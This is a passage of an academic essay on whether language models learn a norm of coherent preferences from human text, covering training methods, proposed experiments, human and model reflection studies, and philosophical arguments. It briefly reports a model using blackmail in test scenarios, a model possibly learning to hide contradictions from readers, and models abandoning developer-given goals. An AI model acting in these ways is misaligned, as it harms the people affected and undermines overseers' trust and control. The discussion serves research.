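Developers can also train a model to be consistent without giving it a reason. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added an irrelevant cue, such as the user saying he likes a particular wrong answer, and trained the model to give its original response. In a second method, they trained the model's internal activity on the altered prompt to match its activity on the plain one.

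Both methods made the models less likely to go along with a user's wrong answer, and neither required anyone to write new model answers. A model trained this way might pass a test for a norm it doesn't hold. For instance, it might reject a false complaint about a conflict only because it has learned to ignore misleading remarks.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes to measure and penalise violations of the axioms of rational choice directly. Its simplest penalty is for incoherent probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent to no rain. By its own estimates, a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains is worth 30 cents, and so is one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. Someone who sells the model both tickets at that price collects 60 cents and pays out 50 cents whatever the weather. The penalty is this guaranteed profit of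 10 cents for each dollar staked.

A second penalty covers preferences between goods. Suppose a model with $12 to spend buys 2 apples and 5 loaves when apples cost $1 and loaves $2. When the prices are swapped, it buys 5 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $9. If more food is always better, no utility function fits both choices. The contradiction disappears only if we ignore alternatives that cost about three quarters of the budget or more, so the penalty is about 25 per cent. A third penalty tests whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can together explain a model's investments.

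These penalties are appealing because they require neither human labels nor a view about what the model should want, but Andrews stresses that a model with terrible goals could avoid every penalty. They would also make it harder to tell where a finished model's coherence came from, since training with them could make its preferences coherent whether or not it had learned from human text that inconsistency is a mistake. Success on the penalised choices need not extend to others, as with the penalties that Buchanan and Foster added to their training for risk attitudes.

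Rewarding good results can improve coherence even when nobody penalises incoherence. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast events. The training rewarded only accuracy, but the model's forecasts also became harder to exploit. This is some of the best evidence for outcome-driven optimisation in language models. However, perfectly accurate forecasts cannot contradict one another, so a model that becomes more accurate will usually become more coherent too. Preferences, such as a model's preference between a pet parrot and property rights for AI systems, have no comparable right answers that would make them coherent.

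A developer could also ask for consistency in a constitution or specification, which is a document that sets out how its model should behave, and train the model on that document. The model would then have learned the norm from text written to teach it, and reinforcement learning might also have rewarded it for complying. Finding the norm in the finished model would not show that ordinary human writing was enough to teach it.

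### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies the amount of training text about consistency while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this by training two copies of a model on matched collections of text, one with passages about consistency and one without. But if those passages also contained people's consistent choices, any difference between the copies could come from a ranking learned from those choices. The experiment should therefore vary the choices separately from the discussion of consistency.

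One experiment would train base models on collections of stories about people choosing among invented things, such as three imaginary fruits, so that no human ranking of them already exists. In half of the collections, everyone's choices would follow the same ranking. In the other half, each person would choose in a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and nobody would remark on it. Half of the collections of each kind would also contain passages in which people criticise and correct inconsistency on other subjects. The table shows what a base model should do after training on each collection.

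| | Choices follow one ranking | Choices form cycles |
|---|---|---|
| **No passages about consistency** | Few cycles, copied from the stories | Many cycles, seldom corrected |
| **Passages about consistency** | Few cycles, which could have either cause | Fewer cycles or more corrections, but only if the model has learned the norm and applies it to itself |

The bottom right cell matters most, because the norm and the copied choices have opposite effects there. If the passages didn't affect the cycles, the model might still have learned to criticise inconsistency in others. The passages should also be about people, because ordinary human writing rarely describes an AI's preferences. Documents about a consistent AI could teach a model to play that part, just as documents about an AI that loves animals could.

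The collections would need the same length, difficulty and range of subjects. Nutter and colleagues set a good example by replacing each of their invented documents with ordinary text of the same length in the comparison group. The experiment would also need several random seeds, because chance alone changed some of the biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured.

The researchers would then put every copy through the same post-training and test it after each stage. If outcome-driven optimisation is the main cause, preference cycles should persist after instruction training, then fall in all four groups once the models are trained on tasks where cyclic choices reduce the reward. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model would be especially informative because it leaves out human demonstrations. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a version of OLMo 3 7B trained this way,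 which its developers have released along with versions from the usual stages. Researchers could count preference cycles in all of these without training anything new.

Grafting could make the experiment cheaper. Researchers would train one copy of the base model on a collection with the passages and another on its matched comparison, subtract the second copy's parameters from the first's, and add the difference to a finished model. But this skips the post-training that might weaken the norm. When Nutter and colleagues grafted the effect of the documents about good values onto Nemotron after its instruction training, the model used blackmail in 1.2 per cent of tests, against 31.5 per cent for a model trained on the documents before instruction training. Grafting can therefore show what the passages teach, but not how much of that would remain after post-training.

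Adding passages also cannot show that existing models learned consistency in this way, since any pretrained model has already been trained on a lot of text about contradiction. To test that, researchers would have to remove the passages and pretrain a model from scratch. A filter could easily find essays on money pumps, but it would also have to catch passing criticism of inconsistency, such as a politician quoting an opponent's old speeches against her. Removing all of this would take out much of the best argument and explanation in the corpus, and the model might become less consistent only because it reasoned less well. To control for this, researchers would have to train a comparison model on a corpus with an equal amount of equally careful writing on other subjects removed.

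The remaining difficulty is model size. Lu and colleagues could train six versions of their model because it was so small, but in Mazeika's experiments a model of that size barely seemed to represent the value of outcomes. If the passages had no effect on such a model, the reason might only be that the model was too small to learn the norm.

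## Reflection experiments: what people and models do about their own inconsistencies

One way to test whether people have a norm of consistency is to show them two of their own choices that conflict and see what they do. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s. The results suggest what a model could have learned from human text, and how hard it is to tell whether people who correct their choices do so sincerely.

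### Savage changes his mind

In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that lead many people to violate independence. Leonard Savage, a founder of expected utility theory, discussed a version of them in 1954. The table shows Savage's four gambles as lotteries with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
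| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, because it would make him rich for certain, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, because an 11 per cent chance felt much the same as a 10 per cent chance. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4, so they should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, choosing between gambles 1 and 2 is identical to choosing between gambles 3 and 4. When Savage saw this, he kept gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he accepted that preferences are subjective and in one sense cannot be wrong.

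The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a test based on this kind of reaction. A choice is irrational for a person if she would want to change it after someone explained its inconsistency to her. If she understands the explanation and keeps her choice, she is not irrational by this test. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have looked for such mistakes since Gilboa called for such experiments in 2010.

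### How often other people do the same

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) describes two early experiments. In 1968, MacCrimmon gave people decisions in which they tend to violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against their choices in problems like Allais's, and few changed their minds. In a conversation like MacCrimmon's, a person might give way because she is embarrassed in front of an expert. This is less likely in Slovic and Tversky's experiment, because the arguments were written and supported both sides.

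Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to remove this pressure by having people choose their own rules first. They showed 110 people, mostly students, abstract rules drawn with coloured circles and asked whether each rule should make choices for them. Someone who accepted transitivity and then picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Participants also saw each rule's opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". They then chose between lotteries for real money. If their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and the choices side by side and could change either, both or neither.

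Eighty-three per cent of people accepted transitivity, and the same share accepted independence. Only 11 per cent accepted the opposite of transitivity and 14 per cent the opposite of independence. The table shows what people did when they had broken a rule they accepted. The rows do not add up to 100 because some people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.

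| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Its opposite | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence (online) | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite (online) | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

People seem to defend transitivity more readily than independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against comparing the axioms directly, because they picked lotteries that would provoke violations and because independence, which involves mixtures of lotteries, may be harder to understand. Comparing each axiom with its opposite largely avoids this problem. Nobody changed their lottery choices to fit the opposite of transitivity, so a general willingness to follow rules cannot explain why so many changed them to fit transitivity.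 It might explain the changes people made to fit independence, because in the online experiment, which had 500 participants, people were just as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence.

Online participants who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the independence axiom less often. Those with below-average scores changed their lotteries to fit it in 36 per cent of conflicts and gave up the axiom in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27 and 30 per cent).

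In the laboratory, people who accepted an axiom broke it about as often as people who did not (30 versus 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance). Tversky's students were therefore not unusual in making cyclic choices and then saying that preferences should be transitive. If models have learned norms from people like these, accepting transitivity will not necessarily make them choose in cycles less often. But it should make them willing to correct a cycle when they see one, and more willing than they are to correct an Allais choice.

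### Does reasoning bring models closer to the axioms?

A model that reasons before it answers could in principle do what Savage did. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without written reasoning on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For completeness, they asked each question in both orders and counted a violation if the model changed its answer or refused to compare the options. For transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble and never switch back. For independence, they mixed the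 same third lottery into both options and checked whether the model's choice stayed the same.

Models that reasoned satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. This agrees with the ladder test, where reasoning raised most models' pass rates. But the prompts for continuity and independence told the models to maximise their monetary gain, which a model can do by arithmetic. Given the same instruction for Savage's table, it would choose gamble 2 over gamble 1 (an average payoff of $695,000 against $500,000) and gamble 4 over gamble 3 ($250,000 against $55,000). These choices satisfy independence, but the model would have made them without comparing the two choices.

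The completeness and transitivity questions did not always come with a goal, so they are better evidence that reasoning makes a model's own preferences more orderly, but they are still poor evidence of a norm. In one example, a small Qwen3 model had to say whether it preferred $20 or $30. It reasoned at length that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then it answered "B", the $30. A model checking its answers for consistency should have caught the mismatch, since the conclusion and the answer were next to each other.

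Telling models to act angry, joyful, sad or afraid made them violate the axioms slightly more often, and stronger instructions had a larger effect. We would expect this if the consistency belongs to the calm assistant that a model normally plays. However, Tak and colleagues got a similar drop by adding an "emotion" directly to the model's internal activity, without asking it to play a role, so the manipulation may simply have disrupted its reasoning. A role can also reduce consistency without any emotion. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which models made less consistent spending decisions when they played specialists such as a biotechnology expert or an economist, even though an economist ought to be unusually consistent.

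### Prices that a trader could exploit

Reasoning does not remove every inconsistency that could cost a model money. Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell a mug or a notebook and the highest price they would pay for the same item. The selling prices were lower on average, whereas people usually set higher prices for selling than for buying. If a model would sell a mug for $8 and buy it for $10, a trader could repeatedly buy the mug and sell it back, making $2 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful name a fair price instead of bargaining for themselves.

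The forum post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes a similar conflict in four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In its example, a business can call either a lead with an 80 per cent chance of a $300 job or one with a 20 per cent chance of a $1,400 job. A model recommends calling the first, but in a separate session it puts a higher price on the second. (The post treats the two as equally valuable on average, but they are worth $240 and $280.) Suppose the model would pay $260 for the second lead and sell the first for $220. A trader could sell it the second lead, swap that for the first, which it prefers, and then buy the first back, leaving the model with a $40 loss.

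Actual losses may be much smaller. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) collected GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 14 related forecasting questions about stocks and calculated how much a bettor could win from them whatever happened. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 per cent of the money staked, and reached 1 per cent in only 6 of 100 sets of forecasts. The paper tested for inconsistent beliefs rather than inconsistent preferences, but if inconsistent preferences lead to equally small losses, training on outcomes would do little to correct them.

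Researchers can also repair a model's answers from outside. In 2025, Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper constructed money pumps against language models, then processed the outputs to make them consistent. That protects the user but doesn't show what a model would do if it noticed the loss itself.

A better test would offer a model the whole series of trades in one conversation, so it could detect that it had ended up with the same mug and less money. A refusal to pay again might still show only that the model avoids losing money. A model that treats consistency as a norm should also try to correct the cycle when no money is involved.

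### Showing a model its own preference cycles

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) worried that a capable model might abandon the goals its developers had given it once it examined them. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between cards from Dominion, a game in which players gradually build up a deck. The models compared every pair of cards in random sets of six and said which card they would rather have at a given point in the game. The researchers then found the cycles in each model's choices and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove them.

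GPT-4 formed fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and always chose to remove them, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them. In three of the six versions of the question, the model was asked whether it wanted to keep the cycle, and in the other three whether it wanted to remove it, so GPT-4 was not just saying "yes" to everything. When one card was strictly better than another, GPT-4 picked it in all 400 trials and GPT-3.5-turbo in 389, so the cycles were not due to complete ignorance of the game.

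This is the most direct evidence that a model treats its own preference cycles as mistakes, but it is weaker than the 100 per cent rate makes it look. GPT-4 only had to answer yes or no. The researchers did not ask it which preference it would change or have it compare the cards again. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had to make the changes themselves, and in up to 12 per cent of the conflicts over transitivity, their new choices still violated it. The question also used the phrase "preference cycle", which most writers use for something undesirable, so GPT-4 could have given the expected answer without applying any standard to itself. Dominion is also a game with a winner, so a player may want to remove a cycle because it is bad strategy. That is little evidence about whether she would correct a cycle among outcomes she values for their own sake.

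It is also unclear whether such a cycle reflects the model's own preferences in the way that Savage's choices reflected his. If the model switches between several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, showing it the cycle would be like showing Alice a cycle made up of one answer each from her, Bob and Carol. She could reasonably reply that she had nothing to correct. Researchers should therefore repeat the questions and check that the cycle recurs before asking the model to explain it.

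Talking to a model does not change its parameters, so a correction it makes in one conversation normally doesn't carry over to the next. Researchers who ask the same questions in a new conversation should expect the same cycle, even if the model corrected it before. They can still test whether the correction extends to new choices later in the same conversation, or whether the model keeps to it when a new conversation includes a record of what it decided.

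Without such a record, a correction would last only if the model were trained on it. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Betz and Richardson in which language models gave more coherent probabilities after training on their own outputs. A model could perhaps make its preferences more coherent in the same way, by resolving conflicts among them in writing and then training on the results.

### Correcting a mistake or pleasing the user

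A model that corrects a cycle after a user points it out may only be deferring to the user. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) asked models to select among fictional candidates by fixed rules, then withdrew some of the support for the answer. The models tended to change their answers even when the remaining information still justified them.

Using a model that never changes its answer when challenged would not be enough, because it might refuse to correct a real cycle even if it had learned that cycles are mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a message that only applies pressure, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", from one that supplies new evidence, and warns that training a model to resist pressure can also make it worse at responding to evidence.

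A better control, based on Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules, would press the model equally hard to become less consistent. Researchers would take some sets of three choices that form a cycle and some that do not. A user would ask the model to change an answer in half the sets of each kind and to leave its answers alone in the other half. The wording would be the same throughout and would include no arguments, since the arguments for consistency are better known and probably more persuasive.

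| Choices and request | If the model follows a norm | If the model defers to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle; user wants a change | Removes the cycle | Removes the cycle |
| Cycle; user wants no change | Objects or removes the cycle | Keeps the cycle |
| No cycle; user wants a change that creates one | Refuses | Creates a cycle |
| No cycle; user wants no change | Keeps its answers | Keeps its answers |

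Suppose a model removes 90 per cent of its cycles on request but also creates one 80 per cent of the time when asked. Most of its corrections probably reflect deference to the user. If it creates one only 10 per cent of the time, it clearly favours consistency. The pressure has to be mild, because a model that always did what the user wanted would score 100 per cent on both measures, hiding any preference of its own. Training a model to resist pressure should lower both rates, so the effect of that training is less likely to be mistaken for a norm of coherence.

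Researchers would also need to repeat the questions without any comment, since a cycle caused by noise will often disappear on its own. They could also look at which answer the model changes. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle. A model with a stable ranking behind its noisy answers should usually reverse the preference it holds least firmly, and should end up with the same ranking each time. If the model has only learned that cycles are mistakes, its choice of which preference to reverse would be arbitrary, so it might end up with ABC in one conversation and BCA in the next.

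## Philosophical arguments: would a learned norm of coherence survive reflection?

When Savage found that his choices conflicted with independence, he changed one of them, though he could have decided that independence was not a rule he had to follow. Suppose a language model has learned from text to treat preference cycles as mistakes. That norm survives reflection if the model still treats them as mistakes after working through the arguments on both sides. Philosophers have disagreed about those arguments for decades, so the text would contain no agreed answer for the model to copy.

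### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to reform?

The obvious defence of the norm is that incoherence can leave an agent worse off by its own standards. An agent with cyclic preferences can lose something it values to a money pump, so it has a reason to remove the cycle.

Grace, who defended a version of the coherence argument against Shah, has also raised a puzzle about this reasoning. The pizza buyer dislikes ending up a penny poorer, but he liked every trade that got him there. If he counts the result as a loss, why shouldn't he count the trades as gains? He can't tell from his preferences which judgment he should act on.

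Her other example is an agent that values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. It will buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, and both trades seem fair to it. If $1 is as good as an apple, and an apple is as good as $2, then $1 is as good as $2. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth one apple and also two apples. Grace suggests that such inferences eventually leave the agent implicitly indifferent between a great many things, much as anything follows from a contradiction in logic. The agent could then call it an improvement to become either more or less coherent. She has the impression that people become more coherent over time, and asks why they change in that direction.

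The best reply is that her derivation uses transitivity. It goes from "$1 is as good as an apple" and "an apple is as good as $2" to "$1 is as good as $2", but this agent's preferences aren't transitive. Offered $1 or $2, it takes $2, so it isn't indifferent between them and can regret the lost dollar.

This is only a partial defense of the argument from cost. The agent does regard the result as a loss, but it has no reason to trust that comparison over the two that led to the loss. It could become consistent by settling on one price for apples, or by no longer caring about a dollar. Most people would settle on a price, because they care more about where a series of trades leaves them than about how attractive each trade looked. A model that has learned from human writing probably has the same priority. The argument from cost would then work for it, but the argument can't give this priority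 to a model that lacks it.

Even a model that avoids losses could keep its cyclic preferences and refuse the last trade. Some cycles will also never lead to a loss. If a chatbot prefers a kayak to a parrot, a parrot to a horse and a horse to a kayak, nobody will offer it those trades. The threat of loss therefore supports coherence only where something is at stake, while the norm requires it much more widely.

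### A requirement and a reason to obey it

A model could accept that a preference cycle is irrational, and therefore a mistake even when it is harmless, but still ask why that matters. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, compares rationality to Catholicism, which requires people to abstain from meat on Fridays. Eating meat on a Friday is incorrect by that rule, but we can still ask whether anyone has a reason to follow it. Similarly, rationality may require transitive preferences without anyone having a reason to make theirs transitive.

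Niko Kolodny's paper *Why Be Rational?* (2005) concludes that the requirements of rationality do not give us reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates one difficulty for the view that they do, using the example of Ava, who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. If rationality requires her to intend whatever she believes she ought to do, and its requirements give her reasons, then her belief gives her a reason to intend to kill everyone.

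Many philosophers reply that rationality forbids only the combination of believing you ought to do something and not intending to do it. Ava can satisfy that requirement by dropping the belief. Transitivity fits this view well, since it forbids holding a set of three preferences together and can be satisfied by changing any one of them.

The reply doesn't fully remove the difficulty. Suppose a model prefers saving a child to saving a giraffe, a giraffe to a painting, and a painting to a child. It can remove the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences.

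| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Painting over child | Child, giraffe, painting |
| Child over giraffe | Giraffe, painting, child |
| Giraffe over painting | Painting, child, giraffe |

All three rankings are coherent, and only the first is decent. Suppose incoherence by itself gave the model a reason to remove the cycle, and that a reason to do something is also a reason to do it in any way that works. Then the model would have some reason to put the child last. Kiesewetter argues in *The Normativity of Rationality* that requirements on combinations of attitudes lead to unacceptable conclusions of this kind. Others reject the second assumption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

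Kolodny also asks what part such a reason could play in anyone's thinking. People decide what to believe by looking at the evidence and don't normally ask whether a belief would make them more coherent. A model deciding between the child and the painting should likewise think about them rather than about its own coherence.

Broome is not convinced by Kolodny and is inclined to think rationality does give us reasons, but he can't find an argument that shows it. His best attempt starts from what he calls the rational faculty, the dispositions and abilities that make people satisfy many of rationality's requirements. Having this faculty is probably part of the best available means of achieving much of what we ought to achieve, so plausibly we ought to have it.

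It doesn't follow that we have a reason to satisfy each requirement. Someone who ought to take a drug for a serious disease has no reason to feel unsteady on her feet, even if the drug will make her unsteady. Satisfying a requirement can also do harm. A man who ought to sell his car, but wrongly believes he ought not to, will probably keep it if he is rational.

Under Broome's argument, a reflective model could still keep a general disposition to avoid cycles because the disposition is useful, and could treat any particular cycle as a sign that the disposition isn't working well. Broome uses the same idea to explain why calling someone irrational can be a fair criticism even if she had no reason to satisfy the requirement she broke.

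He assumes, however, that people could not have a better faculty that makes exceptions where rationality misleads them, because those exceptions would depend on complicated facts about the world. This assumption may be less plausible for a model. Developers can train a model to check for cycles in financial advice and ignore them in small talk about kayaks, so the case for a norm with no exceptions is weaker.

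### Two attempts to answer Kolodny

*Fitting Things Together* (Way, 2022), a review of Alex Worsnip's book of the same name, describes an answer on which coherence is harder to give up. According to Worsnip, a set of attitudes is incoherent if part of having them is being disposed to revise at least one when conscious of them all. It is hard to imagine someone who believes that it is raining, believes that it isn't, notices both beliefs and feels no pressure to change either.

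If preference cycles are incoherent in this sense, a model wouldn't need an argument to start removing one. A model that had all three preferences in view and no disposition to revise any of them wouldn't fully have those preferences. This would explain why GPT-4 always agreed to remove its cycles, though a tendency to give expected answers would explain it too. But some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw that they had violated transitivity and changed nothing. Worsnip could say that those people had the disposition but didn't act on it. That is possible, but it makes his account difficult to test on a model.

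Worsnip also replies to Kolodny's point about deliberation. When people wonder who will win the World Cup, they don't decide separately whether Brazil will win and whether France will. He thinks they are responding to a reason of coherence not to consider believing that both will win. Way objects that a fact about football explains this more naturally, namely that Brazil and France can't both win.

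No such fact prevents someone from preferring a kayak to a parrot, a parrot to a horse and a horse to a kayak. But if a model with these preferences is offered all three, it will prefer another option to whichever one it picks. The choice itself therefore gives the model a reason to compare all three together before choosing, without a separate norm. A model that only faces two options at a time would not have this reason.

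Other philosophers explain why incoherence is bad entirely by the reasons for each attitude. Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, contrasts this approach with the view that rationality is internal coherence, which leaves open whether we have any reason to be rational. On his own account, incoherence matters because it guarantees that at least one of the attitudes lacks proper support. For example, the evidence can never adequately support both a belief and its denial.

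This works for the child, the giraffe and the painting, since at least one of those preferences must be wrong, but less well for the kayak, the parrot and the horse. If there is no strong reason to prefer any of these to another, each preference in the cycle is permissible by itself, so the cycle doesn't guarantee a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel case of an optional trip to the supermarket that requires a bicycle. It's fine to intend to go, to believe that going requires getting on the bike, or not to intend to get on it, but all three together are irrational. A model persuaded by Kiesewetter should therefore worry about cycles in moral questions but might leave its cycles in matters of taste alone.

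### Does it matter that the norm came from text?

Reflection could cover where the norm came from as well as what supports it, and learning its origin might make the model less confident in it.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes an argument of this kind about human values. She targets realists, who think that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and realists must explain how that influence relates to the independent truths. If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values were right. If our ancestors survived because they could detect the truths, realists are offering a scientific hypothesis. Street thinks a better hypothesis is that people who judged that they should look after their children left more descendants, whether or not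 the judgement was true.

A similar argument about the norm of coherence would go like this:

1. The model treats preference cycles as mistakes because training rewarded it for predicting what people write.
2. This training would have given it the same attitude whether or not cycles really are mistakes.
3. So if the attitude is correct, that is a coincidence.
4. Once the model knows this, it should stop trusting the attitude.

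The weak point is the claim that the training would have had the same result either way. The model's attitude depends on the attitudes of the human writers it learned to predict, and some of them had seen inconsistency do harm. If cyclic preferences had never harmed anybody, people might have written about them differently, and the model would have learned something else. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that even moral attitudes could track moral facts more plausibly than most philosophers assume. Coherence is an easier case, because anyone can observe a person paying a penny to end up where he started. But this defends only the claim that cycles can be harmful, since nobody has observed that a harmless cycle is a mistake.

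Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, answers Street by taking two cases separately, and the same strategy works here. If cycles are bad for those who have them, then the influences that made people condemn cycles pushed them, and later the model, in the right direction. If cycles aren't bad, then the norm is mistaken, whatever its origin. Either way, the model has to find out whether cycles are bad, and it can't learn that from the history of its training.

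The model's ability to assess money pumps comes from training on text, and so does its ability to assess the argument about origins. Anyone who distrusts its assessment of money pumps for that reason has the same reason to distrust its assessment of the argument about origins.

Street thinks antirealists, who hold that values depend on the attitudes of those who have them, can accept that non-rational causes shaped our judgements. For an antirealist model, a norm would not be suspect just because it came from predicting words. The test would be whether the norm fits with the other things the model values.

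The origin of a model's coherence norm could still matter as evidence of what the norm is. If a model discovered that it avoids contradictions because annotators marked down answers that looked inconsistent, it might suspect that it had learned to hide contradictions from readers rather than to avoid them. It would need to know which norm it had learned before deciding whether to keep it.

### Would the model's moral norms fall too?

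A model also learned from text that cruelty and lying are wrong. If coming from text is enough to discredit the norm against preference cycles, it discredits those norms too. The model could then abandon all of them or conclude that an argument with this result must be flawed.

Philosophers call the latter move a companions-in-guilt argument. It defends something under suspicion by pointing out that the same suspicion applies to something we can't give up. A lecture handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out a common reply of this type to Street. If her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and hardly anyone wants to say that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes.

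Terence Cuneo's book *The Normative Web* (2007) argues more generally that if there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what anyone ought to believe. Since there are facts about what we ought to believe, there must be moral facts too. The philosopher Chris Heathwood replied in 2009 that the two kinds of fact are different. Calling a belief reasonable may just mean that the evidence makes it probable, which is an ordinary descriptive fact, but calling an act wrong doesn't seem to reduce to any description in this way. If he is right, someone can doubt moral facts without doubting that evidence supports beliefs.

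The norm against preference cycles has less support than the norms against contradictory beliefs and cruelty. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, and cruelty hurts somebody, but a preference cycle can involve no falsehood and hurt nobody. The doubt about origins applies equally to everything the model learned from text, but Kolodny's demand for a reason is much harder to meet for coherence than for kindness. Broome thinks moral requirements surely give us reasons, though philosophers have trouble explaining why.

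A model could therefore give up its objection to harmless cycles because it found no reason for it, and still keep its objection to cruelty. It couldn't justify treating the two norms differently by their origin. This matters for safety because a model that rejected everything it had learned by imitation would lose the values its developers most wanted it to keep.

### Using consistency to judge consistency

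When the model weighs these arguments, it rejects conclusions that conflict with their premises. It might seem that reflection can't fail to support consistency:

1. Reflecting on a norm means checking which claims fit together and giving up some that don't.
2. So a model that reflects is already using a norm of consistency.
3. A model that uses a norm in judging that same norm will tend to approve of it.

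If this were the whole defence, it would be weak, because bad rules can also be used to justify themselves. For example, a gambler who expects the future to be the opposite of the past can argue that his method will work now because it has always failed before.

A better test is whether the norm could have failed to survive reflection. For beliefs, it is hard to see how it could, since a model that no longer treated contradictions as errors couldn't count any argument as a refutation. This doesn't prove that consistent beliefs are better, but neither the model nor anyone else can examine the question without relying on consistency, so the circularity is hard to hold against the model.

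A learned norm of coherent preferences could easily fail to survive reflection. The claim "There is no reason to make my preferences transitive" is consistent, and a model could reach it by consistent reasoning, much as Kolodny reached his conclusion. The argument from self-support conflates consistent beliefs, which reflection needs, with coherent preferences, which it mostly doesn't need. The circularity is therefore not vicious for preferences, but it also gives the norm little support.

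Reflection needs some coherence among preferences to end in a decision. Suppose the model is considering whether to keep the norm, weaken it or drop it, and prefers keeping to weakening, weakening to dropping, and dropping to keeping. Whichever option it chooses, it prefers another. It can settle only if there is an option to which it prefers none of the others. This gives the model a reason to avoid cycles among the options it is deciding between, but not among its preferences about unrelated things, such as parrots and kayaks.

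Christine Korsgaard argues for the stronger claim that some coherence is part of being an agent at all. If a person always acted on her strongest impulse, her impulses would determine what she did, and she would not really decide anything. To act, she has to follow principles that unify her impulses. On this view, an agent can't seriously ask whether to give up coherence altogether, because that would mean giving up the ability to decide.

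The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections to arguments of this type. One is that agency may not require as much coherence as rationality does. Tversky's students, for example, were agents even though their preferences were cyclic. The other is that we may have no reason to be agents. David Enoch raised this objection in 2006 by imagining a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim Korsgaard thinks agents must have, and asking why anyone should mind being one.

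Enoch's question sounds contrived when we ask it of a person, who can't choose to stop being an agent, but less so when we ask it of a language model, which may play many characters and need not be one agent across all its conversations. Korsgaard's argument could show that a model needs some coherence while it is making a decision in a conversation. But the argument gives no obvious reason why the model's answers should agree from one conversation to another, and researchers have counted most of the cycles across separate conversations.

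### Keeping transitivity and dropping completeness

The human writing that language models learn from also includes objections to consistency. Ralph Waldo Emerson wrote in 1841 that "a foolish consistency is the hobgoblin of little minds". He was criticizing people who cling to old opinions to avoid contradicting what they said before. His objection is compatible with a norm against preference cycles, because someone who changes her mind replaces her old preference with a new one and needn't hold both.

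The view that some values can't be compared is a bigger threat to a norm of coherence, because it rejects completeness. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that utility functions leave out this incomparability in human values and that rational agents don't need globally coherent preferences. They suggest that developers could build AI systems whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit any utility function.

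So the norm might survive in part. The arguments support transitivity more strongly than completeness. Cyclic preferences can lead to losses, and people who accept transitivity usually correct their violations of it. But an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid being money-pumped by following Thornley's rule.

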